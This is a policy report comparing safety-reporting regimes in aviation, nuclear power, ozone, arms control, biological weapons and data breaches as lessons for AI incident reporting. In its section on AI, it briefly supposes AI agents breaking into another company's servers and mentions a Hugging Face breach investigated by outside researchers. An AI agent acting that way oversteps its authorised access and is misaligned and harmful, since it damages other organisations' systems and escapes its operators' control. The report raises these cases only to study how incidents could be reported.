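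### Whether voluntary reports prevent accidents

Flying has become safer. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), written for the airlines' association IATA, reports one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. Over the same period, airlines also bought better aircraft, improved training and installed better warning systems. ASRS is open to everyone in American aviation, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

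The number of reports can't settle the question either. Reports to ASRS rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by the late 1990s, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The increase could reflect more danger, more flying or more trust. The FAA warns that ASRS data should not generally be used to measure trends, since people report only some events and their reasons for reporting differ. It considers the data much better for identifying hazards.

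A few effects are easier to trace. Billings and colleagues counted 108 responses to the first 130 ASRS alerts, and 70 showed that someone had acted or would act on the problem. In 19 of those cases the work had begun before the alert arrived, which leaves 51 where the alert may have made a difference. NASA says ASRS reports contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit activity during critical stages of flight. It also traces the beginnings of the airliner collision avoidance system to ASRS, though engineers had worked on the idea since the 1950s. Congress made the equipment compulsory only after a collision between two aircraft over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

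That order of events is consistent with the best direct evidence on how airlines learn. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied whether US airlines improved after different kinds of event. Airlines responded to their own and other airlines' accidents, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen nevertheless thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots and found that confidential reporting helped, but that chances to learn were often missing, especially where a pilot had made a poor decision.

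The worst recent failure came on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In the 39 months before 2025, airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of those cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Homendy told FlightGlobal that the figures came from a voluntary safety reporting system the FAA could have used at any time.

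The FAA had mostly looked at these events one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Board staff also found that employees feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that would make their facility look bad. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers. Aviation's widely admired reporting culture had produced evidence of a growing danger, but the FAA failed to analyse it, as it had failed to resolve TWA's complaint in 1970.

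### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

Something similar to the TWA story happened in nuclear power. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, but their reactor was at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues about what could have happened, but the company did not pass the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

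Before the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of significant events and sends the lessons to every plant. Roughly every two years, it also sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, watch people work and grade the results. The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

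This goes well beyond an exchange of information, even though no statute requires it. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the utilities' motive. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, so each company had reason to care how well the others were run. They also had little to lose by helping one another, because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

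INPO's influence still depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. INPO spent years criticising the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little effect until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility a damning assessment, and the utility's top executives left.

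American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. Sudden automatic shutdowns fell from several a year at the average reactor to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident and stationed its own inspectors at the plants.

Neither body was infallible. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's operator later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its employees had made to the NRC about inspections of the lid. INPO's findings are private, so outsiders have trouble judging how well it does. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold event reports that INPO had shared voluntarily, reasoning in part that disclosure might end the sharing.

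### The nuclear conventions

The Soviet government told no other country about the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines for such notices the year before, but they were not binding. That summer, negotiators drafted a binding treaty in about four weeks. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it took effect in October.

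The convention turned a non-binding reporting arrangement into a legal duty. A state must give immediate notice of an accident whose radioactive release has crossed, or may cross, a border and could matter for safety in another country. But the duty covers very few events. Three Mile Island would probably not have triggered it, because so little radiation escaped, and notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. The convention also created no inspectors. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has accepted it. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, it might have been unclear whether the convention required notice even if a country had admitted responsibility.

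The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers how countries run their civilian nuclear power plants. Its members must have a licensing system and an effectively independent regulator, and must take "appropriate steps" on matters such as design and emergency planning. Every three years, each member reports on its own performance, and the others question it at a closed meeting. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention has high obligation, low precision and almost no delegation. The negotiators chose this arrangement deliberately, expecting peer pressure and a shared interest in safety to secure compliance in place of penalties.

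Japan's experience counts heavily against that expectation. The country's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, which is hard to reconcile with the convention's requirement to separate the two functions. Members had reviewed one another's reports four times before the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, and Japan kept the arrangement after every review. It created a separate regulator the year after the accident.

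Switzerland then proposed an amendment requiring new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination beyond the site. The same aim would guide improvements to existing plants. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave members under different rules. Operators of old plants would also have faced expensive changes. In February 2015 the members gave up on an amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has similar aims but no legal force.

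In July 2014, the European Union wrote a similar objective into binding law and required regular peer reviews on specific topics. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that a small, willing group can cooperate more deeply than a large one. The EU also had a court and a habit of making common rules, which the convention's members as a whole lacked.

Accidents preceded nearly all of these changes, and most led to both binding and voluntary measures.

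| Accident | Binding measure that followed | Voluntary measure that followed |
|---|---|---|
| TWA 514, 1974 | Ground-warning equipment on large US airliners | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New NRC requirements for plants | INPO |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Early Notification Convention | World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart of INPO |
| Fukushima, 2011 | EU nuclear safety directive | Vienna Declaration |

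The TWA crash prompted both the reporting system and the FAA's order requiring the ground-warning equipment, so the order isn't evidence that reporting leads to stricter rules. The order came within weeks of the crash, more than a year before NASA received its first report. Reporting may have improved later rules, such as the 1981 cockpit rule, but neither industry's history contains a clear case in which routine reports alone persuaded reluctant governments to accept a new binding limit. The nuclear agreements that did produce inspected limits concern weapons, and they arose differently.

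### Design lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting in aviation and nuclear power with reporting in seven other fields in the United States: pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They did not test whether reporting was worth its cost, so their lessons are about how to build a reporting system once a government has decided to have one.

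One estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them. Most industries collect these reports through voluntary systems, which can easily fail. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, and hired NASA to run the railway version too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it achieved little.

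The choice of recipient matters not only because of fear but also because a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work, as happened in Washington's control towers. An independent agency has less reason to ignore such incidents. Reports from several kinds of people also fill gaps. Pesticide poisonings, for example, reach officials through farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because no single group sees the whole problem. But adding channels can create redundant work. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

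Anonymity limits what investigators can learn, because they can't ask an anonymous person what happened next. NASA therefore collects the sender's name and later deletes it. Professionals may care more about protection from lawsuits than about anonymity. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits can also write less down, in which case even their compulsory reports contain little.

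Vague or narrow thresholds make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. When US rules on vehicle defects were unclear, carmakers denied that faults were related to safety, including one that later led the manufacturer to issue a recall. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, which is unusually direct evidence that how a reporting rule is worded can change how much harm people suffer.

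Finally, people stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary systems are effective only if people believe a report will bring a meaningful response. ASRS treated responding to reporters as part of its job from the start. A sender used to receive the stamped strip within days, often with a personal note from the analyst, along with fresh forms and the latest safety newsletter. California's confidential reports on AI have no comparable feedback yet, and the companies that file them may never learn what the state did with them.

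### What would carry over to AI

Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary systems are the right model for AI. One difficulty is that there are too few AI developers to keep reports anonymous. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity because many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes. But if a report described hundreds of agents breaking into another company's servers, readers could narrow the developer down to the handful of companies able to run them. Removing names would protect an individual engineer better than an employer, though colleagues might still guess who the engineer was.

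INPO shows that a small group can manage without anonymity if its members believe they will share the blame for a disaster. AI developers have some reason to believe this, since one company's accident could bring strict rules for all of them. But they also compete directly, so a developer that explains a failure in detail may reveal to rivals how it trains its models, whereas a utility lost nothing when a plant in another state copied its procedures. Competition law can also make companies cautious about sharing. Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum exchanges information, but so far it has no visiting teams that grade each member and no insurer that charges more for a bad grade.

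Causes are also harder to establish in AI than in aviation. A captain who descends too early can usually explain why, and that explanation provides most of an ASRS report's value. An engineer can often describe exactly what an AI agent did but not why its training made it behave that way. Unlike aviation investigators, who can't repeat a crash, AI investigators can run the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, but only if they have access to the model and its records. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, but no equivalent of Annex 13 obliges a developer to admit outside investigators after a serious accident. Such a duty would probably transfer to AI better than voluntary reporting does, because it doesn't depend on trust among rivals or on hiding anyone's identity.

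Pilots have a strong reason to report to NASA within ten days, because the report can save their licence from suspension. AI engineers hold no licence, so such a waiver would offer them nothing. They mainly have to fear their employer, and whistleblower protection deals with that fear more directly. AI companies don't need an operating licence either. A nuclear operator that hides an event risks losing the right to run its plant, while a large AI developer that fails to report in California risks only a fine.

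The lack of a licence also makes a safe harbour less valuable, since it would protect developers only from a small penalty, and a waiver like the FAA's does not cover lawsuits. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, can see the reports, whereas NASA keeps reports from the enforcer. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would come closer to the threat that encourages reporting in aviation and nuclear power, but Congress would have to grant it separately.

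## Information-sharing treaties that became binding limits

In aviation and nuclear power, regulators already had binding powers when safety reporting began. Three sets of international agreements began with information sharing and added binding rules later. In 1985 governments agreed to share research on the ozone layer, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase out the main chemicals that damage it. Nuclear inspectors started with single reactors and later gained access to countries' entire nuclear industries. In Europe, governments that had promised only to announce their largest military exercises later destroyed tens of thousands of weapons.

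Two rival accounts explain why this happened. In one, the early agreement prepared the way for the later one by producing data that everyone trusted, getting officials used to working together, and creating bodies that could draft and check new rules. In the other, an outside change such as a discovery, a scandal or a new leader altered what governments wanted, and limits would have followed without the early agreement. Dates help to distinguish the two, because a government that changed its mind for reasons unconnected with the first agreement would probably have done so without it. Participants' recollections also help, though people tend to credit whatever they worked on.

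### From ozone research to a ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer.

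| Date | Agreement | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, monitoring and exchange of information |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | CFCs frozen at 1986 levels from 1989, cut by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998; yearly data on production and trade; trade limits on non-members |
| June 1990 | London revisions | CFCs phased out by 2000; more chemicals covered; a fund for developing countries |

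The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) also commits members to control activities that prove to damage the ozone layer, but it sets no figures or dates. In 1985 the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pushed for limits on CFCs, but they could not agree with the European Community on what to limit. The conference instead passed a resolution, reproduced on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl, that called for a workshop on control measures and authorised the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to convene a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987".

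Governments met that deadline by signing the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The Vienna Convention took effect only in September 1988, so its legal duties to exchange data can't have produced the first cuts. The resolution that set the deadline is a more likely cause.

One of the hardest disputes before Montreal was whether to limit consumption or production. The United States wanted to limit each country's consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, while the Europeans wanted to limit production alone. Robert Reinstein, an American negotiator, described the dispute to ADST, which collects the oral histories of US diplomats. Europe exported about 40% of its output, so under a production limit it could have supplied its own market by exporting less, leaving its foreign customers short. Over dinner, Reinstein and a European counterpart concluded that the treaty would have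 to limit both. Their instructions barred them from proposing this, so they had a Swedish delegate propose it. The two men knew each other from negotiations over steel, so their trust did not come from the exchange of ozone data.

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and then consider doing the same for products that contained them. Reinstein says the aim was to show countries such as South Korea that they would not profit by staying out. Otherwise a manufacturer there could have kept using cheap CFCs and undercut American refrigerators. According to Reinstein, every country eventually joined and members never had to impose the restrictions. Downs and colleagues argue that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement, which fits this case because the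 protocol contained both the first cuts and the trade penalty.

Another provision made later tightening easier. Members can deepen the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounts for at least half of members' total consumption, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it. This saved time after the London meeting. The faster schedule agreed there for the original chemicals took effect about eight months later, in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The part that added new chemicals and the fund needed ratification and took effect only in August 1992, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth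 Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

### The ozone hole, DuPont and the workshop

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40% below its 1960s level. Participants disagree about how much this "ozone hole" mattered. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, says in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Reinstein, who misdates the 50% cut to 1992, remembers the hole as one of the big events affecting the negotiations. Both could be right, since delegates could leave an unexplained finding out of their scientific case and still feel the public alarm it caused. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's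 Money in the Air*, call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one.

The discovery also came from outside the convention, from a British station that had measured ozone for decades. Benedick says the British government, which opposed serious controls on CFCs, stopped paying for the mission in 1985, and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding because they wanted the uncertainty resolved, whatever the answer.

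Those manufacturers also had commercial reasons to change sides. DuPont, the largest producer, had been making little money from its main CFCs since the United States restricted their use in spray cans in the 1970s. It had identified possible substitutes by the end of that decade, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that these were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and that only government action could create a market for them. DuPont also expected strict American rules if there were no international ones. In September 1986, three months before formal talks opened, an alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls.

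However, the same history contains some of the best evidence for the value of reporting. Through its trade association, DuPont had helped to build a reliable system for reporting CFC production. The figures showed that output was growing again, as sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than replaced those lost for spray cans. In mid-1986 two DuPont specialists calculated the effects of continued growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that output should not rise further. The reported data therefore helped to change a reluctant company's position, or at least gave it a respectable reason for a change that also suited its business. But companies had been reporting to their own association, not under a treaty.

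The workshop governments had requested at Vienna is a more direct link. UNEP held it in two parts, the first on the production and use of CFCs and the second comparing ways to control them. The second part took place in Leesburg, Virginia, the same month the industry alliance changed its position. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits the Leesburg meeting with helping to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real and an international agreement was worth pursuing.

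Historians differ over how far to generalise from this. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives a primary role to a network of scientists and officials who gathered information and took it to governments and manufacturers. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, doubts that a united scientific assessment drove the Montreal agreement, because perhaps the most important assessment appeared only in 1988, the year after governments signed the agreement. He gives more weight to the spray-can ban, the small number of producers (five firms dominated world output) and the image of an ozone hole, which made a slow decline in ozone seem urgent.

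The late assessment helps explain the London revisions. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned by 1.7% to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, which the models behind the Montreal cuts had not predicted. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Developing countries remained a problem, because their use was growing and they objected to paying for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In London the parties agreed to create a fund in return for their cooperation.

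Former opponents accepted cuts mainly because of the ozone hole and the prospect of a new market. By then, negotiators already had a mandate, a workshop and a target date because of the Vienna conference. Without these, countries might still have agreed on a protocol, but probably not by 1987.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which include accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Unlike the ozone convention, safeguards involved outside verification from the start, but at first they covered very little. The agency applied them to fuel for a Japanese research reactor in 1959 and adopted its first general system in 1961, for small reactors only. Between 1964 and 1968, it extended the system to large reactors and to plants that make or reprocess fuel.

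Each agreement covered only the facilities or material it named. A country could admit inspectors to one reactor and build another beside it that they had no right to inspect. Most countries accepted inspections because the supplier of a reactor or its fuel insisted on them, but some suppliers did not. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor as development aid, requiring a promise of peaceful use but no inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

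The binding limit came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The IAEA's members agreed on a model for these comprehensive safeguards agreements in 1971, and the first, with Finland, took effect the following year.

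The earlier system made this easier, because negotiators could give the job to an agency that already had inspectors and working procedures. But the agency's existence had not won over the Soviet Union, which opposed safeguards until 1963, when it began to support them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An American plan for international control of nuclear technology had failed in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Superpower interests therefore explain the limit better than a decade of reactor inspections does, though the inspections help explain how compliance could be checked.

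Inspections under comprehensive safeguards in practice covered only what a state declared, and Iraq exploited this weakness. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear site, where inspectors repeatedly accounted for the declared material, most recently in November 1990. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The earlier findings were correct about the declared material but gave false reassurance about everything else. An AI regulator that tests only the models a developer chooses to declare would have the same weakness.

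The agency's governing board responded in 1992 by confirming that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. The same year, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples from the plant indicated that North Korea had done so several times. A declaration can reveal such a discrepancy when there is an independent measurement to compare it with. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty.

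The board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, after four years of preparation that included trials in willing countries. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting. They can also take samples from the surroundings to look for traces of undeclared work.

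Governments did not agree to this access during almost two decades of comprehensive safeguards, and they took another six years to agree after Iraq's military defeat exposed its programme. The decision was therefore mostly due to an outside event, but the existing agency shaped the protocol's content, because its staff had the experience to identify what was missing and the means to test new methods. Even then, the protocol bound only the states that chose to accept it. More than 140 have done so, but Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 without ever ratifying it.

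### Military exercises in Europe

An army can use an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, as Soviet-led forces did before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments signed in 1975, therefore included a promise to announce large exercises in advance. A briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library says that smaller European countries had urged the measure, and calls it modest but significant. According to a cable declassified by the US Department of State (2014), one side proposed 60 days' notice and the other countered with five. They settled on 21. Both superpowers preferred to keep the promise voluntary.

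| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding, though not a treaty |
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops upwards |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |
| Limits on exercises | None | Over 40,000 troops only if listed in the previous year's calendar; over 75,000 only if announced in the calendar two years ahead |

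Governments announced exercises under the Helsinki rules. By March 1978, NATO had given notice of seven above the threshold, the Warsaw Pact six and non-aligned countries one (Hansard 1978). NATO also announced smaller exercises, which made up five of its first eight notices (Hansard 1976). Governments announced 72 large exercises between 1975 and 1986, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions, according to an article by Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, for the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process.

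The system was least useful when the parties most needed it. In September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise nearby but did not say how many troops would take part. Richter describes implementation throughout the period as limited and selective. Follow-up conferences in Belgrade and Madrid produced no new measures, though the Madrid meeting agreed in 1983 to hold another conference in Stockholm.

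The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 and achieved little until Mikhail Gorbachev began to change Soviet policy after taking power in March 1985. The main obstacle was inspection, which Soviet governments had long treated as a cover for spying. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm to announce that his country would accept inspection. Governments adopted the new rules the following month. A country cannot refuse a request for an inspection. It must answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, although it may keep them away from sensitive points. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

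Supporters of the preparation account can point to the Madrid mandate. Eighteen months before Gorbachev took power, it settled that new measures would cover all of Europe, including far more Soviet territory than the 250-kilometre border strip in the Helsinki rules. Delegates in Stockholm had also spent more than a year on the details before Soviet policy changed, and they then needed only another eighteen months to finish an unusually precise agreement. Richter, though, concludes that governments could improve these measures only once they had a general understanding about détente and the political will to cooperate.

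A parallel negotiation is stronger evidence for the outside-change account. From 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks on reducing their forces in Central Europe. The talks involved most of the same governments and ran alongside the exchange of exercise notices for more than a decade, yet they ended in early 1989 without any reductions. The two sides never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there, and the exercise notices did little to settle the question.

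In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. New talks opened in March 1989, and in November 1990 the same two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each side to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and required detailed data exchanges and inspections to verify these limits. Two days before the signing, governments had adopted the Vienna Document, which kept the Stockholm rules and added yearly information about each country's forces and military budget. Two years of Soviet concessions brought the weapons limits that fifteen years of exchanging notices had not. The Stockholm inspections probably helped with the treaty's design, since by then both sides had seen foreign officers inspect their exercises without disaster.

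The treaty did not last. It balanced two alliances, but one dissolved in 1991 and several of its former members later joined the other. Governments signed a revised version in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which NATO members suspended the treaty too. The Vienna Document formally remained in effect, but when Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border, Russia did not answer. Political change had made binding limits possible, and legal force and years of inspections could not preserve them once that change was reversed.

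### How long the limits took

For each binding step, the table gives the time since the preceding agreement and the time since the outside change that might explain the step.

| Binding step | Years since the earlier agreement | Years since the outside change |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5, from the Vienna Convention | 2.3, from the report of the ozone hole |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 7, from the first safeguards system | 5, from the Soviet change of position |
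| Additional Protocol, 1997 | 26, from the model comprehensive agreement | 6, from the exposure of Iraq |
| Stockholm rules, 1986 | 11, from the Helsinki Final Act | 1.5, from Gorbachev taking power |
| Conventional forces treaty, 1990 | 15, from the Helsinki Final Act | 6, from Gorbachev taking power |

These intervals end when governments agreed on a text. The limits took effect later, almost four years after the first agreement on ozone and seventeen years after the first on conventional forces.

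Binding limits came between two and a half and 26 years after an earlier agreement, but between one and a half and six years after an outside change. If earlier agreements gradually built up the conditions for limits, the first set of waits should vary less. The comparison favours the outside-change account, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because anyone who searches the years before a treaty will find some event to credit. The ozone case can't help decide between the accounts, since the convention and the report of the hole came two months apart. The ozone wait also depends on the starting date, and is ten years if counted from UNEP's 1977 plan for international ozone research to the first cuts.

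The early agreements seem to have mattered most after outside circumstances had changed, when governments wanted a limit and had to write one quickly. Some agreements had prepared for this better than others. The Vienna resolution called for officials to negotiate a protocol, with a suggested target year. The Helsinki Final Act contained only a statement that experience might lead to further measures, and governments needed eight years of follow-up meetings to agree on a mandate for the Stockholm talks. One fast case doesn't prove that a target date speeds up negotiations. But governments that can agree only on reporting AI incidents could still set a date for negotiating limits, which would require little of those that remain unconvinced.

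## Agreements that stayed at exchanging information

The ozone, nuclear and European military agreements are well known partly because they became stricter, so they are a poor guide to how often information-sharing agreements do so. If five out of a hundred such agreements later led to binding limits, someone who studied only those five might conclude that sharing information leads to limits, even though it didn't in the other 95 cases. Declarations about biological research, American data breach laws and climate reporting either stopped at exchanging information or later lost their limits, and their records are long enough to be useful.

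### Biological weapons: declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The ban was binding from the start, but the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

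In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange yearly declarations to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", in the words of a United Nations history. The declarations covered four areas, including high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 members expanded the four areas to eight, adding subjects such as vaccine factories and past weapons programmes, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

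Members are supposed to treat the declarations as politically binding, but fewer than half filed one in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. A record 113 members, about 60% of the total, filed in 2024, and 108 had filed by mid-September 2025. No official body analyses what the declarations contain.

Filing a declaration doesn't show that a state is complying. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987 while running an enormous secret weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew from a scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia gave a partial account of it on the new form for past activities.

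The Soviet programme and a similar one in Iraq convinced many members that they needed inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory, sent officials to visit declared sites and allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the nearly finished text. It argued that the protocol would not reliably detect cheating and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The US government kept this position after anthrax letters killed five Americans that autumn.

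Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this case well. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small hidden sample can quickly grow into a large stock, so inspectors would need to see a lot to be confident a state was complying. Many of the same governments had already accepted inspections under the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, which has its own organisation to carry them out. The American chemical industry had supported that treaty, while drug companies were wary of visits under the biological protocol.

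The consensus rule made the American decision harder to get around. Without the rule, the negotiating group could have continued, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China regretted the failure. But because the United States had rejected the text, no other government had to show whether it would have let inspectors in.

Members tried again in 2022 and set up a working group that can propose legally binding measures, including on verification. They urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6% of a draft report by the second day of their August session. But no country is committed to the agreed parts unless all members accept the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions,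 and the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Delegates spent much of that second day on two proposed bodies, one to advise on science and the other to help countries with peaceful research. Neither body would carry out inspections. The group's last scheduled session of the year begins on December 7, and a conference in 2027 will consider the result.

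The declarations have still had some value. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) explains that preparing one lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant work on its territory and brings together ministries that don't usually discuss the subject. This can improve safety in a country that had lost track of its laboratories. But there is broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to judge compliance, and asking for more might lead fewer states to file them.

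### Data breaches: fifty state laws and no general federal one

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies and state agencies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Chance played a large part in its passage. Earlier that year, an intruder had broken into a state payroll database that included the legislators' own details. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind the law, also credited a spelling error and "another bill altogether" (quoted in Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*).

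The disclosures helped the idea spread. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People elsewhere demanded the same information, and the company eventually notified 163,000 people. Laws took effect in eight more states that year and in 19 the next. By 2018 all 50 states had such a law, so a Californian disclosure law had served as a model for other states before SB 53 did.

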